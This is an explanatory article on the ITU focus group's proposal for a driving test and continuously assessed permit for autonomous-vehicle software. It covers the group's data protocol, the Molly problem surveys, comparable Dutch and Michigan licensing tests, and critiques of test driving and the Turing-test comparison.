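# The ITU focus group's proposal for a driving test and permit for AI drivers

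## What the focus group proposed and what it produced

The ITU Focus Group on AI for Autonomous and Assisted Driving (FG-AI4AD) was an international working group that met from January 2020 to September 2022 to prepare standards for judging the software that drives vehicles. Its founders wanted this software, which they called an AI driver, to show by its behaviour in traffic that it drives at least as well as a competent and careful person. They called the idea a Turing Test for the road. The trade article *ITU to devise 'driving test' for autonomous vehicles* (The Robot Report, 2019) called it a driving test, and the ITU suggested it could become the basis for an "International Driving Permit for AI".

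The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies. According to The Robot Report, it is best known for allocating radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Its study groups also write technical standards, called Recommendations, which are not binding until a country writes them into law. Focus groups gather material and draft reports for a parent study group but cannot issue standards themselves. The study group decides whether to turn their work into a Recommendation. Anyone from a member country may join a focus group for free.

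### The three aims and the permit

At the launch in November 2019, the ITU described what it believed the public expected of an AI driver. The software should never drive in a careless, dangerous or reckless way. It should always be aware of possible collisions, and willing and able to avoid them. And it should drive at least as well as a competent, careful human. Much of this vocabulary comes from existing law on human drivers. The first two aims are absolute, while the third is a comparison. Competent people sometimes drive carelessly, so software could match a good human driver and still fail to meet the first aim.

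The name of the test refers to a proposal that the mathematician Alan Turing made in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The focus group's founders took from Turing the idea of judging by outward behaviour, but their test did not involve hidden contestants or fooling a judge. Bryn Balcombe, who became the group's chair, said in ITU's *Towards a 'Turing Test' for AI on our roads* that the test would set the same minimum level of performance in every country. Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes, then head of Latent Logic, a company that modelled human behaviour for autonomous systems, said in the same notice that examiners would look at whether a vehicle can share the road safely with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and whether it can understand and predict what they intend. She wanted performance to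 be measured against the rules of the road, because the technical standards for cars have little to do with how people judge driving.

The permit is named after the document that motorists carry when they drive abroad. A person usually passes one exam and then keeps the licence for years, but the ITU wanted an AI driver's right to its permit to depend on a continuous assessment of its behaviour on the road. Balcombe said before the Budapest workshop of September 2019 that if he were to entrust his daughter's life to an AI driver, he would expect it to meet the three principles throughout every journey. He concluded that somebody would have to keep assessing the software while it was in use. The launch statement did not specify who would do the assessing, who would issue the permit or what would happen to a fleet that lost it.

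### From a motorsport company to a UN agency

The proposal came from the Autonomous Drivers Alliance (ADA), a non-profit association set up by Roborace, a company developing races for driverless cars. Balcombe, Roborace's chief strategy officer, spoke for the alliance. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in late May 2019, the ADA led discussions on whether AI drivers should have to meet the same legal standards as human ones. The workshop in Budapest on 10 September was meant to draft a first roadmap towards performance standards. By then the three aims were worded as things to "prove", which placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to put the software on the road.

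Two weeks later eight organisations formally asked the ITU to create the group. ITU (2019) lists their proposal among its meeting documents. The first sponsor was the ADA's company, followed by Bournemouth University, China Telecom, Huawei, Keio University, a Chinese telematics association, the XPRIZE Foundation and the American firm Ygomi. None of them was a car manufacturer. Study Group 16, the ITU's multimedia group, approved the proposal on 17 October 2019, and the focus group first met in London in January 2020.

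The focus group's terms of reference, which the ITU sent to its members with *Circulaire TSB 209* (2019), separate vehicle performance (the hardware, sensors and computers) from driver performance, which until then had always meant the skill and licensing of people. The United Nations has a forum for each: WP.29 for vehicle regulations and WP.1 for the road traffic conventions. WP.29 had already received a proposal to include real test drives and driving licence tests in the certification of automated vehicles, with an experienced driver as the standard of comparison. The focus group based its work on that proposal, so the idea of a driving test for software predates the ITU's involvement.

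Among the group's tasks were these:

- to write a specification for evaluating AI on the roads, with a minimum performance threshold and a definition of the burden of proof
- to define "careless", "dangerous", "reckless", "aware", "willing", "able", "competent" and "careful" so that software could apply the words and people could still understand them
- to draw up guidelines for using the evaluation in private cars, commercial fleets, public transport and emergency vehicles
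- to plan its introduction worldwide, in line with the goal of ending road deaths and serious injuries by 2050.

The group's overall objective was a "universal minimal performance threshold" for driving software. It had two years from its first meeting, but Study Group 16 later extended its mandate into the autumn of 2022, and it closed on 29 September. The group had more than 350 participants, according to Balcombe's slides for a symposium the next spring, ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023).

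### Three technical reports

The group finished three reports, all with the same main title. FGAI4AD-02, or ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), covers the ethics and law of continual monitoring and introduces the Molly problem, a thought experiment in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl when nobody is looking. FGAI4AD-01, or ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), specifies the data that a vehicle would provide so that others could assess its driving. FGAI4AD-03, which the ITU approved at the same meeting, describes three projects for monitoring automated vehicles, in the Netherlands, Singapore and London. The group first intended these projects to implement the data protocol, but for practical reasons it instead described work already under way at the three sites.

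The data protocol was the part of the proposal that came closest to becoming a standard. To drive, an automated vehicle must keep a running model of where it is, what is near it and how those things are moving. Each manufacturer builds this "world model" in its own way. Under the protocol, every vehicle would translate its model into a common format, based on a dictionary of terms from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, and publish the result for a separate safety monitor to read. The monitor could run on the same computer as the driving software, on another computer in the vehicle, or in a remote data centre. Manufacturers would not have to change how their systems work internally.

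The vehicle would report the time in milliseconds and its own position, identification number, type, heading, speed, length and width. It would also report its acceleration along the road, the curve of its path and how fast it is turning. Steering angle, sideways acceleration and position in the lane would be optional.

The format can record other road users in detail, distinguishing an ordinary pedestrian from a road worker, a wheelchair user from someone on an e-scooter, and a farm animal from a wild one. It can also record an object's speed, acceleration, size and orientation, how long the vehicle has been tracking it, and how confident the vehicle is that it exists. But for each object, the vehicle must give only the time of measurement and two coordinates, with a confidence for each coordinate. Speed is optional, and so is the classification, which would show an investigator whether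 the vehicle had recognised a pedestrian as a pedestrian. The group required so little because the detail of the world model differs from one system to another. As a result, two vehicles could both comply but leave records that differ greatly in how useful they are after a collision.

Another limit is that the data describe what the vehicle perceived, so a person its sensors missed altogether would also be missing from its report. The protocol partly addresses this by keeping its format compatible with messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment, which may have detected what the first vehicle did not.

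### The safe-distance indicator

One field in the protocol comes close to a verdict on the driving. The safe-distance indicator takes the value true or false, and it depends on three measured distances to another road user: lateral (to the side), longitudinal (ahead or behind) and vertical. Each has a minimum safe value. The rule is:

*The indicator is false if lateral distance < minimum lateral distance, and longitudinal distance < minimum longitudinal distance, and vertical distance < minimum vertical distance, all at once and with a confidence of at least 90%. Otherwise it is true.*

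All three conditions must hold at once because two road users are close only if they are close in every direction. With invented minimums of 1.5 metres to the side, 10 metres along the road and 3 metres up or down, a cyclist level with the car and one metre to its side makes the indicator false. If the cyclist is still one metre to the side but 25 metres ahead, the indicator is true. It is also true for a lorry crossing a bridge 6 metres overhead.

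The confidence requirement settles doubtful cases in the vehicle's favour. If the car in the example is only 80% sure that the cyclist is too close, the indicator stays true. A value of true can therefore mean that the gap was wide enough, or that the vehicle could not measure it with enough confidence. The indicator is also in the optional part of the protocol, and the specification gives no figures for any of the three minimums.

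The group designed the protocol for monitoring after the fact, to detect near misses, record them and learn from them. The monitor does not interfere with the driving, so it would not stop a crash. However, the specification allows for a monitor that announces a near miss as it happens. The driving software might then take the announcement into account, for instance in deciding whether to pull over, but the monitor would not make that decision.

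### The missing threshold

The group did not set a pass mark for the driving test. The specification covers the data that would be used in safety metrics, such as the time left before a collision, and in their thresholds, the values at which the driving counts as unsafe. The metrics and thresholds themselves are "out of the scope", and the group expected future standards and regulations to supply them. Balcombe's slides of March 2023, six months after the group had closed, still mark them as "future work".

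FGAI4AD-03 moves further from the original plan. The goal in 2019 was one universal threshold, but three years later it was a common way of measuring performance. The document's scope calls for a framework that would "enable individual entities to set acceptance thresholds for performance", and those entities might be regulators, independent safety organisations, insurers or manufacturers certifying themselves. The three projects worked with their own metrics and thresholds, but their teams agreed that no validated method existed yet.

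ITU's page *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)* lists only the three reports as the group's completed work. The list includes no exam syllabus, pass mark, or scheme for issuing or withdrawing the International Driving Permit for AI named at the launch. Each report has a section for terms it defines itself, but the three sections together contain only two entries, "assisted driving" and "shadow driving" (software making its own decisions in the background while a person drives). Those sections don't define "careless", "competent" or any of the other words on the 2019 list.

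### What became of the protocol

The group sent its final reports to Study Group 16 for action and to several other bodies for information. These included WP.1 and GRVA, the working party under WP.29 that deals with automated and connected vehicles. GRVA had already heard about the Molly problem in ITU (2020), a presentation suggesting that the recorders in automated vehicles should collect more data. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, it also welcomed an update from the chair in May 2022. In January 2023 an ITU expert presented the outcome of the group's work. The session report's paragraph on this describes the protocol as a list of data that "could be used" to monitor automated driving systems, and records no decision to adopt it.

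The protocol moved one step closer to becoming an ITU standard in October 2022, when the vehicle experts in Study Group 16 agreed to start work on a Recommendation with the same content as FGAI4AD-01, provisionally named H.ADSDP-spec. The ITU registered it on 28 November 2022, with Balcombe as editor and a target date of December 2023. The draft missed that date and later passed to Study Group 21, which took over from Study Group 16 for the period 2025 to 2028. Its entry in the ITU's work programme, which dates from September 2024, gives a new target of 2025 and still lists the draft as "under study".

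The records for 2026 show no sign of progress on H.ADSDP-spec. According to ITU (2026), the responsible working party gave consent in March to two vehicle drafts, on generative AI in vehicle multimedia and on voice control. Consent is the step that opens the ITU's quicker approval procedure. According to the ITU's summary of the full study group's July meeting, five more vehicle drafts received consent, on subjects that included automated parking and the detection of distracted drivers. H.ADSDP-spec is in neither list, nor is it among the drafts that the July meeting approved or dropped. An approval at the study group's October 2025 meeting would not appear in these lists, so it remains possible. But the remit of the experts in charge, ITU's *Vehicular multimedia communications, systems, networks, and applications*, still lists the focus group's reports as material to study "towards their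 endorsement". If the experts do endorse the protocol, the ITU will have a standard format for reporting how a vehicle drove, but the choice of metrics and thresholds will still be open.

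## The case for judging software as a driver

Software that drives a car does a job that people have always done, and countries already have rules for how to do it. Supporters of a driving test therefore argued that the same rules should apply to software. They also argued that other road users must be able to predict what the software will do, that a test of behaviour is fair to every design, and that the public will trust automated vehicles only as long as evidence from the road supports that trust.

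### Equal law

At the Budapest workshop in September 2019, Balcombe (2019), in *ADA Turing Test for Autonomous Driving*, traced each of the three aims to existing law, beginning with the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic. Article 7 requires road users not to endanger others, and from this Balcombe derived the aim that software should never drive carelessly, dangerously or recklessly. The article also requires them to avoid all behaviour that might harm people or property, which became the aim that the software should always be aware of possible collisions, and willing and able to avoid them. Article 10 calls for "reasonable and prudent" driving, which he equated with the performance of a competent and careful human.

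He took his definitions of bad driving from national and state law. Under section 3ZA of the UK's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". Under section 2A, it is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. (The Budapest slides place both definitions in section 3ZA, but a second slide deck on the ITU's website cites the correct sections.) Section 316.192 of Florida's statutes defines reckless driving as driving with "wilful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property".

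Both British offences measure driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver, which also appears in the third aim. Software that never falls below that standard has, by definition, never driven carelessly. The standard is an ideal rather than an average, so a good driver who looks at a phone for two seconds is careless for those two seconds, however well they drive otherwise. Courts already apply this standard to people, so if it carries over to software, legislators don't need to invent a new one.

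Recklessness is harder to apply to software, because the Florida definition concerns a person's attitude and an observer can see only what a vehicle does. The phrase "aware, willing and able" also has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Balcombe linked it to Article 7, but he explained the words with general definitions, such as "ready, eager, or prepared to do something" for "willing".

He used motorsport as a model for separating the driver from the machine, comparing the software to a Formula One driver in ITU's *A driving license for autonomous vehicles?*. Technical regulations would cover the car and its electronics, while rules of conduct would cover the software, as they do drivers in the sport. Under one racing rule in the ITU slides, a driver who has left the racing line to defend a position should leave at least one car's width at the edge of the track when moving back before a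 corner. Stewards can enforce this by watching the cars, regardless of who built them.

### Predictability

People in traffic act on guesses about what others will do. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing because the approaching car has begun to slow, and a driver pulls out of a side road because the oncoming van is signalling a turn. The slides on the ITU's website start from the assumption that everyone on the road is paying attention and will try not to crash, though people make mistakes. Software that doesn't behave as others assume could cause crashes even when it works as its makers intended.

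*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vehicle that brakes hard to avoid a hazard, causing the car behind to hit it, and another that lingers in a driver's blind spot, making that driver more likely to cut in. Both vehicles may have sensors and code that work without fault. The paper therefore distinguishes functional safety, which concerns failures and shortcomings of the vehicle's own systems, from behavioural safety, which concerns how the vehicle responds to and interacts with traffic.

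The European Transport Safety Council raised a similar concern three years before the ITU launched its focus group. According to *License tests for autonomous cars* (Taylor, 2016), it asked how cyclists and pedestrians would manage when they could no longer make eye contact with a driver before crossing. In *What if technology takes over all driving tasks?* (2018), Gerben Feddes of RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, went further and assumed that an automated vehicle "has to act like a human" because human drivers will remain on the road for years. The argument supports testing software among people, but it doesn't quite show that the software must act like a human, since trams are predictable without driving like a person.

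### Neutrality between designs

The focus group wanted to treat software like a learner driver, who does not have to explain how their brain recognises a stop sign. FGAI4AD-03 expects any resulting standard to be independent of a vehicle's software architecture. A regulator could then judge a system of hand-written rules and a neural network by the same evidence. Manufacturers could also keep their code secret, and FGAI4AD-01 acknowledges the need to protect intellectual property.

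Reading the code might not help much anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that modern driving systems are hard to interpret, particularly "end-to-end" models, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Their test treats the vehicle as a black box, so the testers cannot set its speed. In trials where another car cuts in front of it, they instead define each trial by the gap between the two vehicles and the difference in their speeds.

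The focus group's proposal is less neutral about software design than a test that only observes the vehicle from outside. An examiner at the kerb needs nothing from the manufacturer, but the proposal's data protocol requires the vehicle to report what it perceives. The alliance's slides describe a test that monitors the software's "self-reported situational awareness". An end-to-end system may not keep an explicit list of the objects around it, in which case its maker would have to add one for the monitor to read.

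### Public trust and the Molly problem

A driving test before launch can show only how the software drove on that day. Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, therefore proposed that the regulator first authorise the behaviour the manufacturer intends, using tests and simulation as evidence, and then monitor actual behaviour on the road. He argued that trust also depends on being able to explain what went wrong. At a 2020 panel described in ITU's *Self-driving cars*, he said that the recorders for automated cars showed only whether a person or the system was in control, or whether one had asked the other to take over, and that no common system could detect a near miss.

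The group used the Molly problem to ask the public what such a record should contain. The Autonomous Drivers Alliance devised it with Matthias Uhl and Sebastian Krügel of the Technical University of Munich as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, in which people choose whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. In the Molly problem, an empty vehicle has already hit Molly, and respondents say what should happen next. The designers left out how the collision happened so that people would think about the many ways it could have.

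The law gives a human driver a clear answer. Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Balcombe (2022), in *AGI Road Safety*, set beside the survey results, requires drivers to stop, keep the site safe and preserve traces that could help to establish responsibility. If someone is hurt, they must also notify the police. The public consultation of 11 to 20 October 2020 asked whether people expected comparable behaviour from software. These are some of the results, as the ITU published them in FGAI4AD-03:

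| Expectation | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software is aware of the collision | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| It stops at the site | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| It alerts the emergency services | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| It can recall when it identified the risk | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| It can recall whether it detected Molly as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| It has similar recall for near misses | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| Software without recall is prohibited from driving | 72% | 15% | 12% |

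The survey had about 300 responses by the time of the panel at the AI for Good summit. The organisers had circulated it beforehand, and ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* invited any visitor to take part. The respondents were therefore volunteers, many of them probably interested in the subject. Krügel told the panel that the people who wanted to keep software without recall off the road were nonetheless "very excited" about automated vehicles. The percentages can't represent the public at large. The word "expect" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either "predict" or "demand".

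Krügel, Uhl and Balcombe avoided some of these problems in a separate 2021 study. They surveyed 1,138 US residents from an online panel and analysed the 612 who correctly answered a question about the scenario they had read. In the scenario, an empty automated vehicle approaches a point where the road narrows. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.2% risk of killing five road workers. If it changes lanes, it has a 1% risk of killing one. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, because 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 × 1.

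The researchers then varied what the vehicle would do after a crash:

- With no information about this, 61% of participants wanted the vehicle to change lanes.
- When it would notice hitting the five workers but not the single worker, 48% wanted it to change lanes.
- When it would notice hitting the single worker but not the five, 72% did.

A vehicle that detected the crash would stop, record it and call the police, while one that didn't detect it would do none of these things. The victims died in either case, so participants gave weight to what the vehicle did after the collision, even though its actions could no longer help anyone.

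In the same study, 91% to 94% of participants said automated vehicles should stop, record the accident and call the police, while 81% to 91% believed they would. On average, participants were more fearful than excited about automated vehicles, so enthusiasts were not the only ones who wanted a record. Participants were less keen to pay for the equipment than to have it. The ITU report FGAI4AD-02 takes this as a sign that the market alone might not provide it.

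Both surveys are good evidence that people want an automated vehicle to notice a collision and account for it, but they do not show that a driving test would predict safety. A vehicle could stop, record and call for help perfectly after every crash and still hit more pedestrians than a human driver would. The consultation also did not ask whether people would still ban software that cannot recall a collision if it crashed less often than software that can.

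### Similar proposals elsewhere

Others had called for a licence before the focus group existed. In 2015 Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that self-driving cars should pass a licensing test, as people do. One of their reasons, according to the university's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, was that sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so the quality of the driving will differ too. Taylor reports that Antonio Avenoso, director of the European Transport Safety Council, urged the EU in April 2016 to introduce a standard "driver's licence" to ensure that automated cars could obey the road rules in all 28 member countries.

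The Dutch plan was more detailed. At a trade fair in 2018 the infrastructure minister, Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, promised a driving licence "for the car itself", and that July Feddes presented RDW's version to a visiting delegation. It had six steps:

1. The software competes with the average human driver in a simulator, using data from simulators that train people.
2. Scale models test its effect on traffic and its resistance to hacking.
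3. The complete vehicle drives on a closed track.
4. It takes an exam of 45 minutes to an hour on public roads, where it must handle situations from a fixed list.
5. The software receives a licence for particular conditions, which can widen in stages from separate guideways to motorways and eventually cities.
6. Monitoring continues in traffic, because an unsafe update or a hack might otherwise go unnoticed. Auditors recheck vehicles that behave abnormally and take them off the road if necessary.

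RDW's benchmark is the average driver, a lower standard than the focus group's competent and careful driver. The Dutch idea came first and then became part of the ITU's effort. Techzine's *Self-propelled cars will also have to take a driving test later on* reported that the Dutch driving-test authority, CBR, worked on a "software driving licence" with RDW and the company RobotTuner. RobotTuner's Jorrit Kuipers later edited FGAI4AD-03, and Balcombe's alliance was working with the Dutch government by 2019.

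RDW has since used extensive driving tests in its approvals without making software the legal driver. In 2026 it approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver-assistance system, after more than a year and a half of tests on its track and on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the person at the wheel remains responsible.

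Researchers at the University of Michigan have come closest to a working exam. Mcity (2019), the university's centre for automated vehicles, published a concept for a voluntary safety test in January 2019, before the ITU's project began. By late 2023 it had a two-part test and had begun using it on a May Mobility shuttle intended for Detroit, according to the university's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023).

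Henry Liu, who runs the centre, called in October 2024 for a national driver's test in the United States. He said in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) that a vehicle should be able to turn left without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign and yield to a small pedestrian. He thought a basic test would be easy for any company ready to deploy widely, and that cities would then resist less. He acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

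Liu and colleagues set out both parts in 2025. The Driver Licensing Test puts the vehicle through known situations. Their demonstration used 14, which correspond to 71.5% of the crash types seen in urban driving. For the cut-in scenario, they took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset, calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with how hard people brake. A trial is high-risk if it requires braking as hard as the hardest 1% of human responses, and the researchers leave out trials that require harder braking than any person managed. Each trial runs three times, and the vehicle fails the whole test if it collides once in any scenario.

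The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. Crashes are so rare that a faithful simulation would need an enormous number of miles, so the researchers make dangerous events more frequent and then correct for it, a method called importance sampling. If a dangerous manoeuvre occurs once in 10,000 encounters on real roads but once in 10 in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

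The team tried both parts in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract, but eight according to the main text. The system's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times an average human driver's rate. The team also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. On Mcity's track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving passed both licensing scenarios the team tried, but two scenarios are too few to judge its driving in general.

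Unlike the focus group, the Michigan researchers set a pass mark. But their licensing test counts only collisions, so a car can pass after missing a pedestrian by a few centimetres, even though a human examiner would fail a learner for that.

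## Objections to a driving test and to the Turing comparison

The Dutch and Michigan exams would test software in a list of traffic situations, much as an examiner tests a learner. Critics doubt that passing such an exam would reveal much about a machine, and some add that a car can drive like a person without being safe. None of them named the focus group, and several wrote before it existed. Their objections concern driving tests for machines in general, test driving as proof of safety, or machines that can be mistaken for people, so some apply to the group's proposal more than others.

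### A test made for people

In 2016 Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argued that the age requirement for a driving licence matters as much as the road test. The minimum age is 16 in most US states, and a 12-year-old who handles a car brilliantly and knows every rule cannot get even a learner's permit. The test can be short because the examiner takes for granted what a 16-year-old already knows and can do.

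Koopman called this maturity. A mature driver notices when something is wrong, stops safely when the car fails, stays off the road when unfit to drive, improvises when something strange happens and makes allowances for other people's mistakes. Koopman accepted that software might avoid stupid choices such as driving drunk, but did not think this gave it good judgement. He suspected that automated systems were especially bad at detecting when they did not understand a situation. Driving software has improved a great deal since 2016, but a short exam still cannot test for most of the qualities of a mature driver.

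Hussein Dia wrote on The Conversation the same year that a driver who sees a football roll into a suburban street will probably stop at once, because a child may be running after it. He wondered how anyone could include such rare moments in a benchmark test.

Koopman preferred to certify the engineering. A trial run can show that a program is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe, so for software on which lives depend, engineers also look at how carefully its makers built and checked it. Koopman treated this rigour as the machine's equivalent of a 16-year-old's maturity. He wanted the US government to require a safety standard such as ISO 26262, which covers the electronics in cars. In his view, anyone who still wanted a driving test would first have to show that the vehicle, the design team or the project had an equivalent of that maturity.

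The focus group can reply that its permit would depend on continuous assessment, which would cover strange situations that no examiner could arrange. Balcombe's later plan also had a regulator examine tests and simulations before launch, which brought it closer to Koopman's position.

But monitoring finds a fault only after it has appeared in traffic. Suppose an update makes a fleet misread one kind of roadworks, causing a dangerous moment once every million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day will have such a moment about every ten days, each time with members of the public nearby. People also learn to drive on public roads, but a bad learner affects only one car, whereas every car in the fleet has the same fault. Once the fault is found, a single update can correct it in all of them. Continuous assessment can therefore get faults corrected sooner, but it does not replace the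 check that Koopman wanted before launch.

Whether exposing the public in this way is acceptable depends on what would happen otherwise. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) presented two medical comparisons. A writer who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence* argued that a drug trial with as many deaths as the road trials of automated vehicles would surely have been stopped. A neurosurgeon wrote in the *New York Times* that researchers also end trials early when a treatment works too well to withhold, and saw driverless cars as such a case. Both comparisons need a control group. Patients die even in trials of good cancer drugs, so researchers want to know whether more would have died without the drug. Making that comparison for driving takes an enormous number of miles.

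### Too few miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), whose abstract Schneier reprints, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles a developer would have to drive its vehicles in real traffic to prove them safe by comparison with human drivers. At the time, crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven.

If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the software's rate is no higher than *r*, a tester must drive so far that this chance falls to 5%:

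*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*

An hour-long road exam covers perhaps 30 miles, which is too few to show that software is at least as safe as human drivers. The software would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. If its death rate were higher than that of human drivers, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

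Good software would often fail the requirement too. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles on average, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even a system twice as safe would fail more than three times in four. It is also unclear whether the earlier miles still count after each major update. A large fleet can cover the distance much faster than a hundred test cars, but it would have to be on the road already.

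The focus group's answer was to look for near misses, which are far more frequent than deaths. If a vehicle had one every 10,000 miles, four million miles would produce about 400, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is 0.04. Balcombe also wanted the test to monitor the software's own assessment of risk, which would provide evidence even on journeys without a near miss.

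All this helps only if near misses predict crashes, which remains an open question. Software may react faster than a person and so pass closer to a cyclist at no greater risk, so counting near misses could overstate its risk. The count would also leave out any pedestrian the sensors failed to detect, understating the risk.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need new ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty would remain regardless. They therefore wanted regulations that could change with the technology. A permit under constant review fits that advice better than a single exam.

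Simulation is another way around the shortage of miles. Nick Reed of Britain's Transport Research Laboratory said in TechRadar's *Forget the Turing test* (2016) that regulators would probably need a mixture of track tests, road tests and validated simulation. But a simulation is only useful if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, and some researchers have used a version of the Turing test to check this.

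### Two meanings of the Turing test

The phrase "Turing Test for the road" can mean that software passes if nobody can tell its driving from a person's, or that it passes if it drives as well as the law expects a person to drive. In its launch statement, the ITU encouraged the first reading by describing Turing's original test as one of behaviour "equivalent to, or indistinguishable from, that of a human". But the three aims in that statement and Balcombe's slides fit only the second reading, because they set a standard of conduct.

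The two readings can give opposite results. A drunk driver drives like a human but meets none of the three aims, while a car that never speeds or follows too closely might be recognizable as a machine within minutes and still meet all three. The blog post *A Turing Test For Self-Driving Cars* (2017) asks why anyone would want a vehicle that is indistinguishable from a "crabby, distracted" human.

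The objection is sound, but it counts more against the test's name and the ITU's explanation of it than against the three aims. However, Cascetta, Carteni and colleagues (2022), in *Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans*, suggested that automated cars could be allowed on the road as long as they were safe and nobody could tell them from human-driven ones in everyday conditions. They reasoned that other drivers would not overreact to such cars and that passengers would not feel uneasy in them.

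### Guessing who is driving

Cascetta and colleagues interviewed 546 passengers in Italy who rode in Level 2 cars, which can steer and control their speed while a person supervises. The passengers could not see the driver and had to say whether the person or the software had just braked, accelerated or kept the car in its lane. In most conditions their answers were statistically no better than guesses. For moderate braking and lane keeping, at over 100 km/h and in heavy congestion, between 62% and 69% of the answers were right.

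People watching from behind did no better than the typical passenger. For *Turing in the Driver's Seat* (2020), Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues filmed a Tesla Model S changing lanes on British motorways and dual carriageways, then showed 60 five-second clips to 769 people online. A person drove in half of the clips and Tesla's Autopilot in the other half, although the person still started Autopilot's lane changes by moving the indicator stalk. Viewers guessed correctly who was driving 17,280 times out of 34,325, or 50.3%.

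Software did worse in an experiment with 69 passengers on real roads. Liu, Wu and colleagues reported an average "humanness" rating of 0.33 for the software and 0.46 for the human driver, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing would give 0.5. They concluded that the software had failed the test.

In all three experiments people only watched or rode along. Tang, Zillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol*, let 30 drivers interact with another car through two linked simulators. Sometimes the other car's driver was a person in a separate room, and sometimes it was a computer model intended to imitate human drivers in safety simulations. The participants believed software controlled every car, and they had to deal with the other car as it merged from a slip road, overtook a lorry or crossed their path to reach another exit. Afterwards they rated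 how realistic its driving was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted ratings below 4 as guesses that the model was driving and ratings above 4 as guesses that a person was, and they left out the 4s.

By this measure, 105 of 156 guesses were right, or 67.3%. The paper's breakdown of the errors seems to have its rows and columns swapped, since it gives the human driver 108 ratings when the experiment could produce only 90. If they are swapped back, participants mistook the model for a person in 40 of 77 cases, but mistook the person for the model in only 11 of 79. Some of the clues also had little to do with the model's driving style. For example, when the model could not merge, the car sometimes ran onto the hard shoulder or vanished.

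A computer can spot differences between automated and human driving that people miss. ICREA's *Are you a robot* describes a system that told the two apart in a simulator with an accuracy of about 80% from video, and about 93% when it also had data on the state of the vehicle it was observing. Whether a car is "indistinguishable" from a human-driven one therefore depends partly on who or what is judging.

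None of these experiments measured how safely the software drove. Stanton and colleagues showed only successful lane changes, so software that failed at one in a thousand would have scored just as well. Passengers also don't always want a machine to drive like a person. In a trial of driverless pods described in Internationales Verkehrswesen, one version copied the way people edge forward to look around a corner. One passenger found this unnatural in a machine, and another said that a pod with sensors on all sides should detect at once whether the way was clear.

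### Should automated cars carry a label?

Stanton and colleagues saw a danger in automated cars that nobody can tell from human-driven ones, though Cascetta and colleagues saw an advantage in them. An automated car may suddenly hand control back to a person, who may then brake hard or swerve. A driver behind who did not know the car was automated might react too late or overreact. Stanton and colleagues therefore wanted automated cars to display their driving mode on every side.

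Toby Walsh (2015) had already proposed such a law in *Turing's Red Flag*. He named it after the British act of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. His law would require designers to make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else, and the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. A car might carry special plates, as learners' cars do, or a flashing magenta light.

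Walsh thought that labelling self-driving cars would help other drivers to predict what the cars would do. They could trust a labelled car to stop when the lights changed, not to pull out aggressively at a junction, and to slow down at a diversion while it worked out where the road now went. The focus group also wanted software to be predictable, but a label makes a car more predictable by telling people that its driver is different. Walsh's law would rule out a test that software passes by being mistaken for a person, but not a test against the legal standard, since a car with a special plate can still be required to drive carefully.

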